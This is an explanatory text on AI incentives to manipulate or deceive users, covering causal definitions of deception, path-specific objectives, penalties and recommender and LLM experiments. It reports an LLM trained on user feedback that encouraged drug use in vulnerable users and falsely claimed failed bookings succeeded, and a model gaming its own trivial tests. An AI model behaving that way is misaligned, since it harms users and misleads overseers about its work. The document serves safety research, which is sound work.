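The polarising feed earns 8 clicks and the matched feed earns 6, so the program shows polarising posts. If it showed them but the user's opinions developed as they would under the matched feed, it would earn only 4 clicks, so it has a control incentive on opinions. The program also intends to make the user partisan, because if the user became partisan under either feed, the matched feed would earn 9 clicks and the program would have no reason to prefer polarising posts. It has subtractive intention too, because the 4 clicks that polarising posts would earn without the change in opinions are fewer than the 6 from the matched feed.

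### When influence counts as deception

Under the 2023 definition by Ward and others, an agent deceives another if it intends to cause the other's decision and the other holds a false belief that the deceiver does not share.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, illustrate this with a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and can hold its position or retreat. An opponent sees what the defender does but not how strong it is, and wants to attack only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for holding if strong or retreating if weak.

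The defender's best policy is always to hold, and the opponent's is to attack only if the defender retreats. A weak defender gets 2 by bluffing, that is, by holding, and 1 by retreating and being attacked. If we guaranteed that no attack would come, retreating would be worth 3, so the weak defender intends to prevent an attack by holding. The bluff is deception because the opponent wrongly acts as though the defender is strong, while the defender knows it is weak.

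Because the definition requires intention, it excludes false beliefs that are only side effects. For example, a recommender might show a funny post that leaves a user with a false idea about a politician. If that idea doesn't affect what the user clicks, the recommender has not deceived the user by this definition, however harmful the idea is. The definition also excludes sincere mistakes and any persuasion that causes no false belief. A polarising feed could therefore manipulate a user without deceiving them.

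In another respect, the definition seems too broad, because it requires an intention about the other agent's decision but not about the false belief. Suppose a shopkeeper cuts the price of an umbrella to sell it to a customer who has misread the weather forecast. The customer buys it only because it is cheap and he expects rain. The shopkeeper knows the day will be dry. All three conditions hold, but most people would not say she deceived him, since she did nothing to cause his mistake.

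### Rewarding the clicks of an uninfluenced user

The graphical test suggests removing the program's reason to influence opinions by changing its objective so that no path runs through them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed this idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. A *path-specific objective* rewards an agent only for the effects of its decision that travel along chosen paths.

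In Carey's example, the program earns the clicks its posts would have received if the user's opinions were what they would have been after seeing inert posts, which change nobody's mind. Write $Z$ for the user's opinions and $\bar d$ for the decision to show inert posts. The program then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[U_{Z_{\bar d}}\big].$$

This is the nested counterfactual from the definition of a control incentive, which here becomes the agent's reward.

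With the new objective, only the column for a user who stays moderate matters. The random feed earns 2, the matched feed 6 and the polarising feed 4, so the program now shows posts that match the user's interests. The change works as follows:

1. The reward depends on the opinions the user would have had after seeing inert posts. The program's choice of posts cannot affect these.
2. The user's actual opinions may still change, but no arrow runs from them to the reward. They lie on no path from the decision to utility, so there can be no control incentive on them and no intention to influence them.
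3. The arrow from the posts to the hypothetical clicks remains. The program still has a control incentive on those clicks, and it intends to get them by showing content the user likes.

The second step rules out an intention only if the program has learned the new objective. A program that still pursued real clicks after training could intend to make users partisan.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend this method for variables they call *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify a good reward for them and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. A person's political beliefs may be an example, since a designer may not know which beliefs to reward or may think it wrong to reward any.

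Having no reason to influence a variable is different from trying to leave it alone. In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. The path-specific objective calculates the reward as though the person stayed where they were, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent will take the short path. It also has no reason to avoid knocking them in by accident.

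Everitt, Fox and colleagues list several other methods that remove control incentives, and Farquhar and colleagues show that many of them can be understood as path-specific objectives. In decoupled approval, for example, the agent receives feedback on a different action from the one it took, so its action cannot influence its own feedback.

### Losing honest influence as well

Removing a path also removes helpful influence along it. A tutoring program, for instance, is supposed to change what its students believe. If its objective ignored every effect on their beliefs, it would have no reason to teach them anything.

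Sahbane and colleagues found this problem in a small experiment with two games. In the war game, they trained the defender as though its choice had no effect on the opponent's decision, and it learned the honest policy. In the other game, one agent sees a number and sends a report to a second agent, which bets on the number. The first agent usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. The first agent's reward depends entirely on the bet, so removing its influence over the second agent left it with nothing to learn from.

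An alternative called *shielding* did better. It checks each candidate policy for deception and keeps the best one that passes, and it found the best honest policy in both games. However, the check went through every possible setting, which would take far too long in a realistic problem. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from.

### Estimating clicks that never happened

Nobody can observe the clicks a user would have made with different opinions, and as with other nested counterfactuals, experiments alone may not determine them. To approximate the user's uninfluenced opinions, Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating how opinions would develop under a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how they normally develop, or holding them at their current value.

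An inaccurate estimate of a user's original opinions may lead the program to show the wrong posts, but it does not restore the incentive to influence opinions as long as the estimate does not depend on the program's decision. If a designer instead based the estimate on clicks made after the program had influenced the user's opinions, there would again be a causal path from the program's decision, through those opinions, to its objective.

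Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed a way to estimate preferences from records of what users were offered and what they chose. The method has three steps:

1. Assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. In their version, the more an item suits a user's current preferences, the more likely the user is to choose it, according to a standard formula from economics.
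2. Train a neural network on past records to estimate each user's next preferences. The training favours estimates that, combined with the assumed rule, make the user's actual next choice likely.
3. To predict the effect of a new recommender, estimate the user's preferences, simulate a choice, add it to the record and repeat.

They tested the method on 10,000 simulated records of ten steps each, because the true preferences are known in a simulation. With real users, a designer could check the predicted choices but not the preferences behind them. The method's estimates were about as good as those of a method that already knew how preferences changed over time, and they stayed fairly accurate when the assumed rule was somewhat wrong.

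### Influence that remains as a side effect

Suppose the user's favourite posts happen to be political, so the matched feed also makes the user partisan. Under the path-specific objective, this feed still earns 6 and the program still shows it. The program then makes the user partisan without intending to.

A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays closed under rough or careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter influences in many directions, but that this could fail if the content a user finds most interesting is also the content that would radicalise them.

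Carey's *impact incentive*, which applied to the loss of Alice's car, covers this kind of influence as well as the intended kind. With $\delta$ as the measure of distance, $c$ as the threshold and $\pi'$ as the baseline policy, an impact incentive on a variable $W$ requires that for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is at least one setting $e$ in which

$$\delta\big(W_{\pi^*}(e),\,W_{\pi'}(e)\big) > c.$$

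In the example, suppose the baseline policy shows inert posts, and the distance is 1 if the user becomes partisan and 0 otherwise. The matched feed is the only optimal policy, and it makes the user partisan, so with a threshold of 0.5 there is an impact incentive on the user's opinions.

The graphical test requires only that the variable and some utility both lie downstream of the decision. If the decision has no path to the variable, the variable is the same under every policy. If the decision has no path to any utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is zero. If both paths exist, we can build a model with an impact incentive by having the variable and the utility each copy the decision.

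The path-specific objective does not change the result of this test. The recommender's posts still affect both the user's opinions and the hypothetical clicks, so the diagram still allows an impact incentive.

### Why a penalty creates a new reason for control

Researchers have also proposed subtracting from an agent's utility a penalty proportional to how far it moves a variable from some baseline. In the original three-feed example, a penalty of 5 for a change in the user's opinions would reduce the value of the polarising feed from 8 to 3, and the program would choose the matched feed instead.

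But the penalty depends on the user's opinions, so it adds an arrow from opinions to utility. Carey points out that this gives the program a control incentive on those opinions, which the penalty was meant to protect.

Suppose a user is reading a book that will change her mind unless the program intervenes. A feed matched to her interests earns 6 clicks but does not counter the book's effect. A feed of reassuring posts earns 4 clicks and keeps her opinions as they were. Without a penalty, the program shows the matched feed. If the objective subtracts 5 for any change from her original opinions, the matched feed scores only 1, so the program shows the reassuring posts with the intention of stopping her from changing her mind.

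The designer could instead penalize the program for the distance between the user's opinions and those she would have had after seeing inert posts. The book would have changed her mind in that case too, so the program would have no reason to protect her from it. But if the posts she liked best led her to reject the book's argument, the program would now incur the penalty, and would have a reason to avoid showing them.

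Carey thinks designers should choose a method based on what they are worried about. If they object to manipulation but are happy for users to change their minds in other ways, a path-specific objective is more suitable. A penalty is better if they have a clear idea of how the variable should behave and want the system to defend it. For example, they may want a recommender to protect its users from content creators who promote extremism.

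He also suggests that a penalty could compare the distribution of opinions across all users under two policies, which an experiment could measure directly. This comparison can miss individual changes that cancel out. If half the users moved from left to right and the other half from right to left, the distribution would stay the same even though everyone had changed their mind.

### Simulated recommenders

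Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulation of recommender systems with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they were shown. The best recommenders in a population periodically replaced the worst, which favoured recommenders that made their users' tastes more predictable. The researchers then changed the scores that decided which recommenders survived, so that influence on users' preferences no longer counted.

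Averaged over 100 runs, preferences drifted less than with ordinary scores, and the recommenders were about as accurate. The change added less than 15% to training time. Removing the incentive could not eliminate the influence in this environment, since preferences drifted even when a recommender chose articles at random. An accurate recommender caused more drift than a random one because it showed users the same topics more often.

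Carroll and colleagues compared short-sighted recommenders, which try to satisfy a user's current preferences, with far-sighted ones, which plan for long-term engagement. They measured how well the items users chose suited three sets of preferences: the users' current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed with a random recommender. They also trained some versions of the recommenders to do well on the last two measures, which in effect penalised shifts in preferences.

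| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences with a random recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but it shifted its users' preferences so far that their later choices would have had no value to them at the start. The short-sighted recommender had no reason to plan for what its users would want later, but it still shifted their preferences noticeably as a side effect.

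With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender scored much better on the users' initial preferences than the short-sighted one did. We would expect this if the far-sighted recommender was using its foresight to keep preferences from changing. The penalty gives it a reason to do so, because users whose preferences stay the same will choose items that suit their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues say they would not want a system that actively tries to keep preferences static.

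These figures come from a simulation that Carroll and colleagues designed so that shifting users' preferences would benefit the recommender. The figures are also calculated from users' true preferences, which a real designer would not have. When the researchers used their learned model of users to both train and evaluate the far-sighted recommender without a penalty, its estimated total was 7.17, but its true total was 3.36. With a penalty, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but were far too high for the one without a penalty, which a designer would most want to catch.

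### Language models trained on people's approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get positive feedback from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and behaved well in almost all cases at the start. Within a few rounds of this training, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use when users wanted encouragement, and to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

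In the therapy conversations, this happened even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from background information that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it behaved appropriately with the others. This could still count as intentional even though the group is small. The model's only gain over treating everyone well would be the vulnerable users' approval, so guaranteeing that approval would remove its reason for treating them differently.

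The experiments differ in what the model could intend. Each therapy conversation was a single exchange, and the user gave feedback immediately. Whether the user later took drugs did not affect the reward, so any such harm would be a side effect of seeking approval. In another experiment, users asked whether to try something harmful, acted on the advice and then gave further feedback. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which could raise their ratings. The user's action was therefore on a causal path to the reward. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic.

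A path-specific objective that ignored the user's later action could remove the incentive in the advice experiment. It would make no difference in the therapy experiment, where that action already had no path to the reward. The designers would have to change the feedback itself there, or add a separate penalty for the harm.

Two other remedies had limited success. Mixing safety data into the training improved the models' scores on safety evaluations but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues also gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad for their reasoning. The reasoning was sometimes consistent with strategic manipulation, but more often it justified whatever the training had rewarded. A model's account of its reasons may therefore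 be a poor guide to whether it intended to influence the user.

*MONA* addresses influence that takes several steps. Its approval reward reflects how useful an overseer expects an action to be later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended partly on passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Over ten runs, its measured reward was high but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA version had a lower measured reward and wrote better programs. No person was involved at that stage, but the experiment models a system that can influence how others will judge its later work.

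The overseer's approval is still part of the reward, so the system has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer. *MONA* says the method cannot prevent such single-step failures, including flattery in a single reply, as in the therapy experiment. It also warns that the problem may get worse if the system can explain its action before the overseer judges it.

The overseer also has to judge each action without seeing its results. If approval depends on what happens afterwards, a path runs from the action through its later consequences to the reward, and *MONA* found that multi-step failures can then return. However, under this restriction the system will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise in advance.
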